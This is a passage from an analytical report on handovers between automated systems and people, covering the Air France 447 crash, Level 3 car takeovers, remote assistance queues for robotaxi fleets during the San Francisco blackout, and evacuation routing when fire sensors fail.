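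Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, a continuous stall warning began, meaning the wings were close to losing lift. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. The captain returned after a minute and a half but could not work out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

The crew had much less information about the fault than the computers did.

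| What the computers had detected or done | What the crew saw or heard |
|---|---|
| Detected a sudden drop in several measured speeds, using monitoring designed to catch blocked probes | No message identifying airspeed as the fault |
| Rejected all three sources of air data | Messages about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of some protections |
| Lost the ability to calculate the limit speeds | A message giving a maximum speed, with no minimum |
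| Resumed calculating guidance whenever the speed data seemed consistent | Green guidance bars that vanished and came back, at times directing a climb |
| Treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid at very low measured speeds | A stall warning that stopped while the aircraft was still stalled |

The stall warning in the last row was especially misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds because the measured speeds had become too low for the computers to treat the other readings as valid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

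The computers could not have supplied the true airspeed, but they had already detected that the measurements were unreliable, so telling the crew this would have needed no new sensor. Such a message might not have saved the flight. Both copilots noticed the problem with the speeds within seconds, but by then the aircraft was already climbing, and they did not connect the problem with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. BEA argues that the many messages took up attention the crew needed for flying, and that none helped them find the procedure.

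Other Air France crews reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise between May 2008 and March 2009, and seven of those reports mentioned a stall warning. BEA studied earlier events and found that crews never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and that most who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant. Those flights did not end in disaster, so a crew can survive a poor handover if they keep the aircraft close to its original attitude and thrust.

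Responsibility for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash is still in dispute. BEA lists the crew's inappropriate control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes, but its investigations do not assign blame. A French court cleared Airbus and Air France in April 2023, finding errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). An appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the prosecutors' submissions, and is appealing to France's highest court.

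### Designing the handover

An early warning is the best-supported improvement for limits the machine can predict, such as roadworks or a motorway exit. Designers can issue it in two stages, with one signal to get ready and a second to act. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 7-second interval gave drivers enough time to understand the situation, while 9 seconds led them to pay more attention to their other task. A two-stage warning would not have helped the crew of Air France 447 in the same way, because the probes froze within a second or two, but the crew could still have prepared for the conditions. Air France had told its pilots about earlier incidents, but this crew never discussed the risk of ice crystals blocking the probes.

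The form of the alert matters less than its timing. In one experiment in the review, drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 2.11 seconds to respond to a visual alert with sound. However, a sound that continues after people have responded can make other warnings harder to notice. On Air France 447, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and BEA thinks the crew may not have picked out the stall warning from the noise.

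The handover message should name what is unreliable and what still works. On Air France 447, it could have told the crew that the airspeed was unreliable and that they should hold a set nose angle and engine power. In a car, it could tell the driver that the camera is blind but the brakes work normally. There are two reasons to think this would help: the accident itself, and the ISAE experiment, in which most participants gave control back to their robot when a plain message replaced the video. Neither is a direct test of such a message during an emergency takeover.

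Designers should also remove any display that depends on the failed source, and keep it off until someone has checked it. On the A330, the autopilot stayed off until a pilot re-engaged it, but the guidance bars came back by themselves. BEA questions that design because their return made the bars seem trustworthy. For the same reason, a car with a failing camera should not keep drawing lane lines on its screen as if they were reliable.

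A gradual transfer could give the driver time to understand the situation before taking on the whole task. A car could keep controlling its speed while the driver takes the steering, then hand over the speed once the steering is steady. The evidence that this helps is thin. On Air France 447, an A330, the handover was abrupt and the pilot's first inputs were far too large, but startle and lack of practice at high altitude could also explain that. A gradual transfer can also leave people unsure who is in control. On the same flight, the copilot on the left briefly took the controls and his colleague took them back, and neither said so. Any transfer in stages therefore needs a clear signal at each stage.

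The evidence is better for leaving stabilising functions on. In a BEA simulation of the first 50 seconds without any pilot input, the A330 rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and altitude changed little. The computers were still stabilising pitch, but in roll they had switched to a direct law, in which the pilot had to counter every disturbance. BEA suggests that the pilot may have had difficulty adjusting to the different handling in pitch and roll. Functions that rely on working sensors should therefore stay on. Those that need the failed source have to be turned off, as the automatic stall protection was, and the crew need to know that they are off.

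The machine also needs a defined action in case nobody responds. Even a generous time limit for takeover needs this fallback, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest, and some may be asleep or ill. A car can stop, as under Regulation 157. An airliner could keep its wings level and its nose angle and thrust steady, using sensors that do not depend on airspeed. The simulation suggests that this might have given the crew more time, although it covered less than a minute and did not test such a function. The machine must also handle a poor response. If a sleepy driver jerks the wheel by 3 degrees and the car treats this as a completed takeover, it will cancel the stop before the driver is really driving. The car should wait for a few seconds of steady control before it cancels the stop.

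Bainbridge's warning about fading skills applies to pilots who rarely fly by hand in cruise. Practice helps only if it resembles the emergency. All three Air France pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous fifteen months, and the pilot flying had done so only four months before. But the exercise was set shortly after take-off, with no alarms and all the normal protections working, and the crews knew what was coming. The two copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, where the margin before a stall is wider than in cruise. BEA concludes that the training did not prepare them for surprise. The Delft participants had ten minutes of practice, while many car owners may get none.

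### Whether a distracted person should be the fallback

Critics of Level 3 driving argue that a distracted person should never be the fallback in an emergency. The car allows the driver to stop paying attention, then depends on that attention when something goes wrong. Two findings support the critics. Some drivers take over much more slowly than most, and drivers given 7 seconds to take over had poor awareness of the situation. The apparently small effect of a phone conversation offers little reassurance because it concerns only the driver's first input, and a driver can promptly turn the wheel towards a car alongside. Liang and colleagues add that a decision to design the car with too little takeover time endangers drivers, even if a court later examines only how the driver reacted.

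Supporters can reply that the alternatives also have problems. If the driver must watch the road constantly, the car relies on people staying alert for longer than they can. If the car must handle every failure alone, many useful systems will stay off the road until they reach Level 4. A distracted driver can also handle a foreseeable limit well. Every participant in the Delft experiment avoided the obstacle with 7 seconds' warning, although they knew a request was coming and the simulator posed no real danger.

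A person who is paying attention may still be unprepared to take control. The copilots of Air France 447 were awake, at the controls and already discussing the weather ahead when the autopilot disconnected, but they lacked both a clear account of the fault and practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

The critics are right about failures that unfold within a few seconds, or that leave the car unable to keep driving safely while it waits. The expected-cost rule agrees with them, since stopping early is better than handing over to a driver who is probably not ready. For slower failures, handing over is reasonable if the car can still stop safely when the driver doesn't respond, because a slow response then leads to a stopped car instead of a crash. J3016 does not require Level 3 cars to be able to stop safely on their own, and a car that can't should not let its driver watch a film.

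## Asking remote operators for help, and what happens when a whole fleet asks at once

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so the person best able to help it may be an operator in another city. That operator doesn't need to respond as quickly as a driver at the wheel, as long as the software keeps the car safe in the meantime. But each operator serves many cars, and in an emergency hundreds of cars across the fleet may ask for help within a few minutes.

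### Remote assistance and remote driving

Remote driving, in which a distant person works the controls, demands far more of the radio link and the operator than remote assistance, in which the software keeps driving.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a car sends an assistant a 4-megabit photograph of a blocked lane. Over a 20-megabit-a-second link, the photograph arrives in a fifth of a second. If congestion slows the link to 1 megabit a second, it takes four seconds, which is tolerable for a car that has stopped. A remote driver, however, needs continuous video from several cameras. Four streams of 5 megabits a second would fill the link at its full speed, and the person could not drive at all at the slower speed.

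Delay also matters more for remote driving than for remote assistance. If video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the driver and the driver's command takes 0.08 seconds to return, a car at 50 km/h travels 5.3 metres during those delays, compared with 1.7 metres at 16 km/h. The driver's reaction time adds to both distances. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a similar limit for remote assistance.

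A late answer should do less harm in remote assistance because the vehicle isn't supposed to depend on it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. But an answer can still be out of date when it arrives. In the 30 seconds an assistant might spend on a question, a cyclist can ride into the path the assistant suggests, so the software has to check the suggestion against current sensor data.

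A remote driver needs to know the car's speed, the state of the road and what is alongside at every moment, without feeling the car move. A remote assistant has to understand only one scene, but usually has not watched the car arrive there. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, its agents do not monitor particular cars. They handle a request, typically in seconds, and return to a common pool.

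### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven US companies about their remote operators. The table combines the companies' letters with their later answers to his staff.

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
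| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | As a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

The delays are not strictly comparable, because Waymo's are medians and others are ranges or worst cases. They also cover only transmission, not the wait for a free operator or the time the operator takes to answer.

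Tesla says in its letter that its operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. An agent can prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move out of the lane at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

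All seven companies declined to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Motional came closest, writing that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That drop in share does not show that the total number of interactions has fallen. Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000, or about 43 cars per agent. The working ratio would differ because some cars are parked at any time and some agents specialise in collisions and other incidents.

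Waymo and Markey disagree about how much distance matters for Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total. Waymo argues that distance matters less than the network, and says its two US centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey replies in his report that the delay from abroad is two-thirds longer. He is right, but the difference is only a tenth of a second each way. That is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to answer, though it would matter much more if the agents drove the cars.

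Markey's concern about qualifications is harder to dismiss, because Waymo's overseas agents need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo does train them in local US road rules, and it reserves the most complex emergencies for staff in the United States. Markey (2026) accepted, in a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, that remote operators are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard.

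### The wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car came upon a school bus loading pupils in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so state law required the car to stop. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that the car asked a remote agent about the bus and drove past after the agent wrongly answered "No". Six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

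Markey asks in his report whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. According to Land Line, the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so neither Waymo's overseas staff nor its slower overseas link was to blame. The NTSB describes the information on its page, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), as preliminary.

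The case also tests the companies' assurance that their software rejects dangerous advice. If an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the software can refuse it because the car's own sensors detect the cyclist. But the car may have asked about the school bus because its software was uncertain, and if so, it had little evidence for overruling the answer.

Designers could require stronger evidence for the riskier action. Passing a bus wrongly could kill a child, while waiting for one unnecessarily delays the car by perhaps a minute. The car could stay put as long as its cameras detect flashing red lights, whatever the agent answers. Alternatively, it could ask a second agent before passing, but two agents looking at the same poor picture may well make the same mistake.

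Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is examining whether the 2025 software recall worked, Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

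### How a queue for help grows

A shortage of operators affects every car that asks for help, whereas a wrong answer affects one car at a time. The figures in this example are invented because companies don't publish their request rates. A company has 2,500 cars and 70 operators. Each request takes an operator 30 seconds, so together they can handle 140 a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every half hour. The resulting 83 requests a minute keep the operators busy about 60% of the time.

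Then the power fails in a city where 1,000 of the cars are driving. Those cars keep meeting dark traffic lights, so each now asks for help every six minutes. They make 167 requests a minute and the other 1,500 cars make 50, for a total of 217. The operators fall behind by 77 requests a minute. At that rate, about 770 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and a new request would wait about five and a half minutes for an operator.

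The queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car sends no further requests. Allowing for that, nearly 400 cars would be waiting after ten minutes. The queue would level off at about 540, only because so many cars would be stopped, and each car would wait just under four minutes. Nearly a third of the waiting cars would be in places where the lights still work, since all the cars share the same operators.

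The wait depends heavily on how long each answer takes. If strange scenes and poor video double that time to a minute, the wait settles at about 18 minutes instead of four. The example leaves out cars that ask for help because another stopped car is blocking them.

### The San Francisco blackout

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 affected about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. Waymo's cars could cross dark intersections on their own, but they still asked for confirmation. Waymo's letter to Markey, written two months after the blackout, helps explain why. The cars may ask for help even when the software can confidently proceed. On an ordinary day, this gives the company a second check with little downside.

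The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that over 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Waymo says its cars crossed at least 7,000 dark signals, so there was roughly one stall for every five signals crossed, although the two counts come from different organizations and not every stall was at a signal. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so either the fleet was larger or the authority counted some cars more than once.

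The stalled cars obstructed each other, other traffic and emergency crews. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to reach him. People had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and firefighters or other first responders moved at least two of them. SFCTA reports that at least three vehicles directly hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

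City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, because the surge in requests from cars slowed answers on its hotline for first responders, and one response took almost an hour. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that when he heard cars were blocking emergency vehicles, he phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately. Waymo suspended the service that evening. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

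The blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, and experts at first told Axios that the cars had probably lost contact with their operators, as Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan reportedly did three months later. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith listed this among several possibilities he labelled as speculation. Another was that the cars had judged all the agents' suggestions unsafe. He also suspected that the queue was poorly managed, which could cause far longer delays than the shortage of operators alone.

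Waymo blames a backlog of confirmation requests, which supports an overloaded queue as the cause but doesn't rule out lost connections on some streets. Records of when each car sent its request, when an agent replied and when the car moved would show how much each cause contributed. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of operators to cars was, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

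Philip Koopman told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to struggle. The thousands of successful crossings support his view of the software, but the software also determined when a car asked for confirmation and where it waited. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that a power cut in California is "not an edge case". She told the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have a backup for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

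Smith would classify a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for help. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car depends on a person to get it out of trouble. He wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition. He has also called for emergency plans that account for lost communications and for remote assistants and retrieval crews being overwhelmed.

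Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark signals more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. SFCTA reports that the company has since given its hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by priority.

### Remedies and their costs

Hiring spare operators is the most direct remedy. In the invented example, the company would need 109 operators instead of 70 to keep up with 217 requests a minute. On a normal day, 67 of them would have nothing to do at any given moment, and their skills could fade, as Bainbridge warned. The company could not wait to hire them until an emergency, because training takes too long; Motional's takes about 60 days. Waymo can shift work to another site if one fails, which protects it against losing operators but not against a surge in demand.

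Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, makes the remaining cars wait longer, but it can free more cars with the same number of answers. Suppose five cars are stuck in a line and the front one asked last. If operators answer in order of arrival, the first four answers don't help because the front car is still blocking the others. Smith points out that this is hard to fix when the software treats each car as independent. Triage also depends on knowing where the cars are and which of them are in an ambulance's way, and the cars may not be able to detect that themselves.

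Applying one answer to many cars saves much more work. An operator could confirm once that the lights are out across a district, and each car there could then treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without asking. If this halved the requests from the blacked-out city, total demand would fall to 133 a minute, just within what the 70 operators can handle. Waymo's power-cut update works similarly. However, a mistake would also spread to every car. A wrong rule could send hundreds of cars through intersections where police are directing traffic, whereas the wrong answer about a bus sent only one car past it. A shared answer therefore needs a limited area and an expiry time, and each car must still check for people and traffic.

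Companies can also set a deadline after which the car acts without an answer, as in the transfer-of-control strategies that Scerri and colleagues studied. With a one-minute deadline in the example, nearly a quarter of requests would go unanswered. The queue would stay short if those cars crossed carefully or parked out of the way, but the deadline would achieve nothing if they stopped in the lane. Waymo says its software already resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, so the requests unanswered at the deadline may be the hardest ones, for which the car's own decisions are least reliable.

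Even with a better default, unnecessary requests would still take up operators' time. Each one adds 30 seconds of work, which delays every car behind it by 0.4 seconds when 70 operators share the load. With 400 cars behind it, a request adds nearly three minutes of waiting in total. A car that is already confident should therefore stop asking for confirmation as the queue grows. This reduces safety slightly at each intersection, and it works only if the car's confidence is well calibrated in a blackout.

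Withdrawing cars early would prevent the queue from forming. Taking 500 of the 1,000 cars off the blacked-out streets would also cut demand to 133 requests a minute. Zoox's letter describes a milder form of this, in which the company monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. The decision has to be quick, because in the example the wait exceeds one minute about two minutes into the blackout.

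Withdrawing the cars takes away transport when people may need it most. San Francisco's rail services were also running at reduced capacity during the blackout, and the Mission District resident had called his Uber because his station was closed. The cars must also drive through the same dark intersections to park, some with passengers on board. Koopman's case for early withdrawal is still strong for a fleet that cannot get answers. A passenger whose ride never comes is usually better off than one whose car has stopped in an intersection, and cars that are off the road don't block ambulances.

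### Rules in California and Texas

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). During an emergency, officials can also send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its vehicles, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Some of the rules took effect immediately, and others are being phased in.

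The 30-second limit applies to calls from firefighters and police, not to requests from cars. It addresses the hotline delays in San Francisco, but a company that meets the limit by moving operators to the phones will respond more slowly to its cars.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars, not to their departure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that, after commenters objected that the draft went beyond state law, the department changed its definition of the closed area to refer to the company's duty to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The department's announcement says that cars inside must leave, but a car stuck in a queue for help might receive the order and be unable to carry it out. An exclusion zone therefore works best if the message arrives before the cars stall, or if the message also allows them to cross dark signals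 without confirmation.

The rules require first responders to have access to a car's manual override, and they set licensing, permit and training standards for remote staff. Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised, which could reveal problems like the 63 retrievals in San Francisco. The announcement does not list the number of requests for remote assistance among the new data. The department can limit a company's fleet size, or the places, speeds and weather in which it operates, if it decides that public safety requires this. That power could do part of what Koopman and Cummings want the extra permits to do.

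Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in June 2026 after the vehicles blocked first responders there. The state will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In July, NHTSA raised the problem of blocked responders with developers.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he would introduce a federal bill covering remote operators' location and qualifications, connection delays, and company reporting. The announcement does not mention a minimum number of operators for a fleet. A company with too few operators could meet strict limits on location and delay and still leave hundreds of cars waiting in a blackout.

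## How evacuation systems choose routes when sensors fail

A stopped robotaxi can wait a few minutes for an operator, but people in a burning building have to start leaving at once. Fixed exit signs can direct them without sensor data, but *Intelligent Evacuation Sign Control Mechanism in IoT-Enabled Multi-Floor Multi-Exit Buildings* points out that these signs may send people towards exits the fire has already reached. Dynamic signs can redirect people, but they rely on sensors to estimate where the fire is, and the fire can destroy those sensors.

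### From detectors to signs

An evacuation system turns sensor readings into directions in five steps.

1. Sense. Detectors measure heat and smoke, and cameras film the people.
2. Estimate. Software works out where the fire and smoke are, how fast they are spreading and how many people are in each area.
3. Map. A graph represents the building. Its nodes are rooms, junctions and landings. Its edges are the passages between them, each with a walking time and a limit on how many people can pass per second.
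4. Calculate. An algorithm picks a route from each node to an exit.
5. Display. Signs, loudspeakers or phones turn the routes into directions.

GETAWAY, a European research project, developed a system of this kind for stations. Its software counts people in live CCTV video, combines the counts with fire detector readings and simulates how the evacuation would unfold. A decision engine uses the results to control the signs. The design also includes a station supervisor.

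Even when everything works, the system's state estimate is slightly old. *Time-Aware and Temperature-Aware Fire Evacuation Path Algorithm in IoT-Enabled Multi-Story Multi-Exit Buildings* describes a design in which temperature sensors periodically send readings to a control station, so the fire can move between reports.

### Safe escape times

Fire engineers judge an escape plan by comparing two times, both measured from the start of the fire. The available safe escape time is how long people have before heat, smoke or toxic gas stops them from escaping. The required safe escape time is how long they need to reach safety, including the time it takes to detect the fire and warn them, and the time they take to start moving, walk and queue. The plan is acceptable if the available time exceeds the required time by a reasonable margin.

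Suppose detection takes 40 seconds, the warning 20, the delay before people move 60, and walking and queuing 90. The required time is 210 seconds. If the available time is 300 seconds, the margin is 90. If the nearest detector has failed and the next one takes 100 seconds longer to respond, the required time rises to 310 seconds and the plan fails, although the fire and the building are the same.

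The available time also differs between routes, and the system can only estimate it. An invented example with two exits shows how much the choice depends on this time. Exit A is 60 seconds from the start but may be blocked, while exit B is 100 seconds from the start and certainly open. People who find exit A blocked must walk back to the start and then go to exit B, which takes 220 seconds in total.

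If p is the chance that exit A is blocked, the average time for people sent there is:

60 × (1 − p) + 220 × p = 60 + 160p

This equals 100 seconds when p is 25%, so a system that minimises average time sends people to A unless the chance of a blockage is above 25%.

But if conditions become deadly 180 seconds after people set off, anyone who finds A blocked will die on the way to B. A system that tolerates a 1% risk of this sends people to B as soon as p exceeds 1%. This limit is a chance constraint, like the one on the car's braking distance. When p is 10%, the rule that minimizes average time still selects A, which is 24 seconds faster on average, but the chance constraint selects B because everyone who goes to A would die in one fire out of ten.

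### Shortest paths that change with time

The standard way to find a quick route is Dijkstra's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. Starting from a person's position, it repeatedly picks the node they could reach soonest among those it has not yet picked, and checks whether they could reach that node's neighbours more quickly through it. When it picks an exit, it has found the fastest route.

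In a fire, the time needed to cross a passage depends on when a person reaches it. A time-dependent version of the algorithm uses the crossing time at the expected arrival and removes passages that will become deadly before the person gets through. Suppose smoke will fill a stair after 70 seconds and the stair takes 20 seconds to descend. Someone who arrives at 45 seconds can use it, but someone who arrives at 55 seconds needs another route. The method gives the fastest route as long as entering a passage later never gets a person out of it earlier.

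Bi and Gelenbe (2013), in *Routing Diverse Evacuees with Cognitive Packets*, predict both when the fire will reach a node and how long the queue there will be. They estimate the fire's arrival time by dividing the node's distance from the fire by an assumed rate of spread, then compare it with the person's arrival time. If the fire is 30 metres away and is assumed to spread at 0.5 metres a second, someone who arrives after 50 seconds should be 10 seconds ahead of it. If the fire spreads twice as fast as assumed, that person arrives 20 seconds behind it. For queues, the software adds expected arrivals to the present queue and subtracts expected departures. If 12 people are waiting, and each second 2 join and 2.5 leave on average, 7 will be waiting after 10 seconds.

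Bi and Gelenbe simulated evacuations of a university building with the version that minimises travel time. They did not test the version that compares arrival times with the fire's. When the building was crowded, more people survived with the queue-aware routes than with Dijkstra's shortest paths. The longest queue at the central staircase fell from 25 people to 16, but new queues formed near the exits.

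Software can also plan for queues by assigning routes one person at a time and reserving a place in each passage for when that person should arrive. Later routes avoid passages that are already full at that time. This may not find the best overall plan, but exact methods take far longer. *Capacity Based Evacuation with Dynamic Exit Signs* (Desmet and Gelenbe, 2013) cites an exact method whose computing time can grow with the sixth power of the number of nodes, so doubling the number of rooms could make it take 64 times as long.

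### How software drives the signs

An evacuation plan assigns each person a route, but a sign shows the same arrow to everyone in front of it. Desmet and Gelenbe solve this by treating evacuees as interchangeable. If 12 people are due at a junction during one time step, six going left and six going right, the sign points left for the first half of the step and right for the second. The sign changes direction only once and doesn't need a sensor to detect who is passing.

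The system needs only people's locations at the start. It then runs the whole schedule from its model of how they walk, so a camera that fails two minutes later does not affect the schedule. For the same reason, the schedule will keep directing people to a stair that becomes blocked after the start.

In simulations where people had individual directions, the plan came close to the fastest possible evacuation. With signs, the results depended on the length of the time step. In evacuations of 25 people, everyone left the first floor within 70 seconds, so with a time step of 144 seconds, a sign meant to send half of them to each staircase could still be showing its first direction when the last person passed. Some of these evacuations took longer than if everyone had followed the shortest path. Shorter steps worked better, but signs that change often may confuse people. The simulated evacuees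 always obeyed the signs.

### Learned routing

If a neural network is trained in advance, most of the computing is done before the emergency. *GPEvac* (Perkins and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a network that directs people away from an armed attacker, who is harder to predict than a fire. Each room is a node in a graph and exchanges information with its neighbours. An extra "global" node connects to every room, so information about a distant attacker or exit doesn't have to pass through a long chain of rooms. The network then scores each possible move from one room to the next.

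Perkins and Chakraborty trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns from rewards and penalties. Training used two school layouts, with 55 and 70 nodes, and ran for 18 million time steps, which took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. The simulated attacker moved at random between neighbouring rooms. The network gained points when people got out, and lost points when people were near the attacker and as time passed.

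The researchers compared the network with two simpler methods. The first sent people along the shortest path to an exit, ignoring the attacker. The second sent people towards an exit only if the whole route stayed at least a set distance from the attacker. Otherwise, it moved them to the neighbouring room furthest from the attacker or kept them where they were. They tuned that distance for each school. The table shows averages over 64 test simulations. Exposure is the share of people in the same room as the attacker, summed over all time steps.

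| Method | Exposure | Time steps to evacuate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 1.27 | 102 |
| Distance rule | 0.52 | 133 |
| GPEvac, median of ten training runs | 0.50 | 177 |
| GPEvac, best training run | 0.43 | 132 |

The best network, which the researchers chose fairly using separate simulations, reduced exposure by 18% compared with the distance rule. The typical network reduced it by only about 3% and took a third longer to get people out. All the tests used the two schools from the training, so they do not show how well the networks would work in an unfamiliar building.

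GPEvac calculates directions for a whole school in 14.73 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, faster than most security cameras produce images, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. Data quality matters more, because the simulator always gave the network the exact positions of the attacker and the evacuees. One of the network's better tactics was to send people who were two or three rooms from the attacker into the hallway before they became trapped. If the attacker's reported position were off by two rooms, the same tactic could send them straight to the attacker. Perkins and Chakraborty acknowledge that real tracking makes errors in chaotic scenes, and suggest giving the network probabilities instead of exact positions.

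Mendoza, Kalanther and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Autonomous Drones for Human-Centered Fire Evacuation in Partially Observable Urban Environments*, simulate two drones that have to find one panicking person in a burning district without knowing where the person starts. One drone searches from high up, and the other flies low, where it can see under trees and reach the person. The drones share what they see, and a network with a memory of past observations steers both.

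In simulation, the drones reached the person in 71% of runs when the starting points, safe zones and fires matched the training. When the person could start anywhere and head anywhere, the rate fell to just over 40%. Among the people they reached, guidance removed more than 70% of the delay caused by panic, on average. If the people they missed are included and counted as no improvement, the figure for the least familiar conditions is roughly 30%. The simulation assumed that the drones could always communicate and that the person would follow once a drone arrived.

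*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different unknown: how many drivers will take the route they are given. The software keeps 3,000 hypotheses about how drivers respond to delays, congestion, familiar roads and the quality of earlier advice. After each 15-minute period, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that best predicted the drivers' choices. It learns nothing from recommending a road that drivers would have taken anyway, because it cannot tell whether they were following the advice.

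Guo and colleagues simulated a three-hour evacuation using highway data from eastern Massachusetts. They scored each method by travel time plus penalties for people who had not reached safety by the end, so lower scores were better. Their method scored 5.3% lower than the best simpler rule, which planned only for current departures but knew exactly how drivers would respond. Updating the hypotheses and other estimates during the evacuation lowered the score by about 3%. Their method scored 88% lower than giving no guidance, but they had chosen a network where guidance was valuable because all the usual routes shared one vulnerable link and a bypass took only about 0.5% longer on clear roads.

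The software also received an error-free report of travel times after every period. A real disaster could interrupt those reports, and Guo and colleagues list sparse data as a subject for future work. Their results, like those for GPEvac and the drones, come only from simulation.

### What fire does to the sensors

Heat destroys the detectors that are closest to the fire and therefore most informative. NIST, the US standards institute, says that most heat detectors work only up to about 150 °C. Flashover, when nearly everything in a room catches fire at once, typically begins at around 600 °C. *Intelligent Evacuation Sign Control Mechanism* cites research in which a fire reached about 260 °C within three to four minutes and flashover temperature within five. A detector in that room would stop working before the fourth minute, when people might still be on the stairs.

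After that, the system receives nothing, which could mean a fire or a fault. Suppose there is a 5% chance that fire has reached the corridor to exit A, and the corridor's detector then stops reporting. If fire would silence the detector 70% of the time and ordinary faults would do so 2% of the time, the chance of a fire there rises to 65%. Software that treats silence as "no alarm" keeps sending people to A. But if the whole floor has lost power, every detector on it is silent whether or not there is a fire, so the chance stays at 5%. That is low enough to choose A if the software compares routes by average time, but too high under the 1% rule. The software therefore has to check whether neighbouring detectors and the power supply failed at the same moment.

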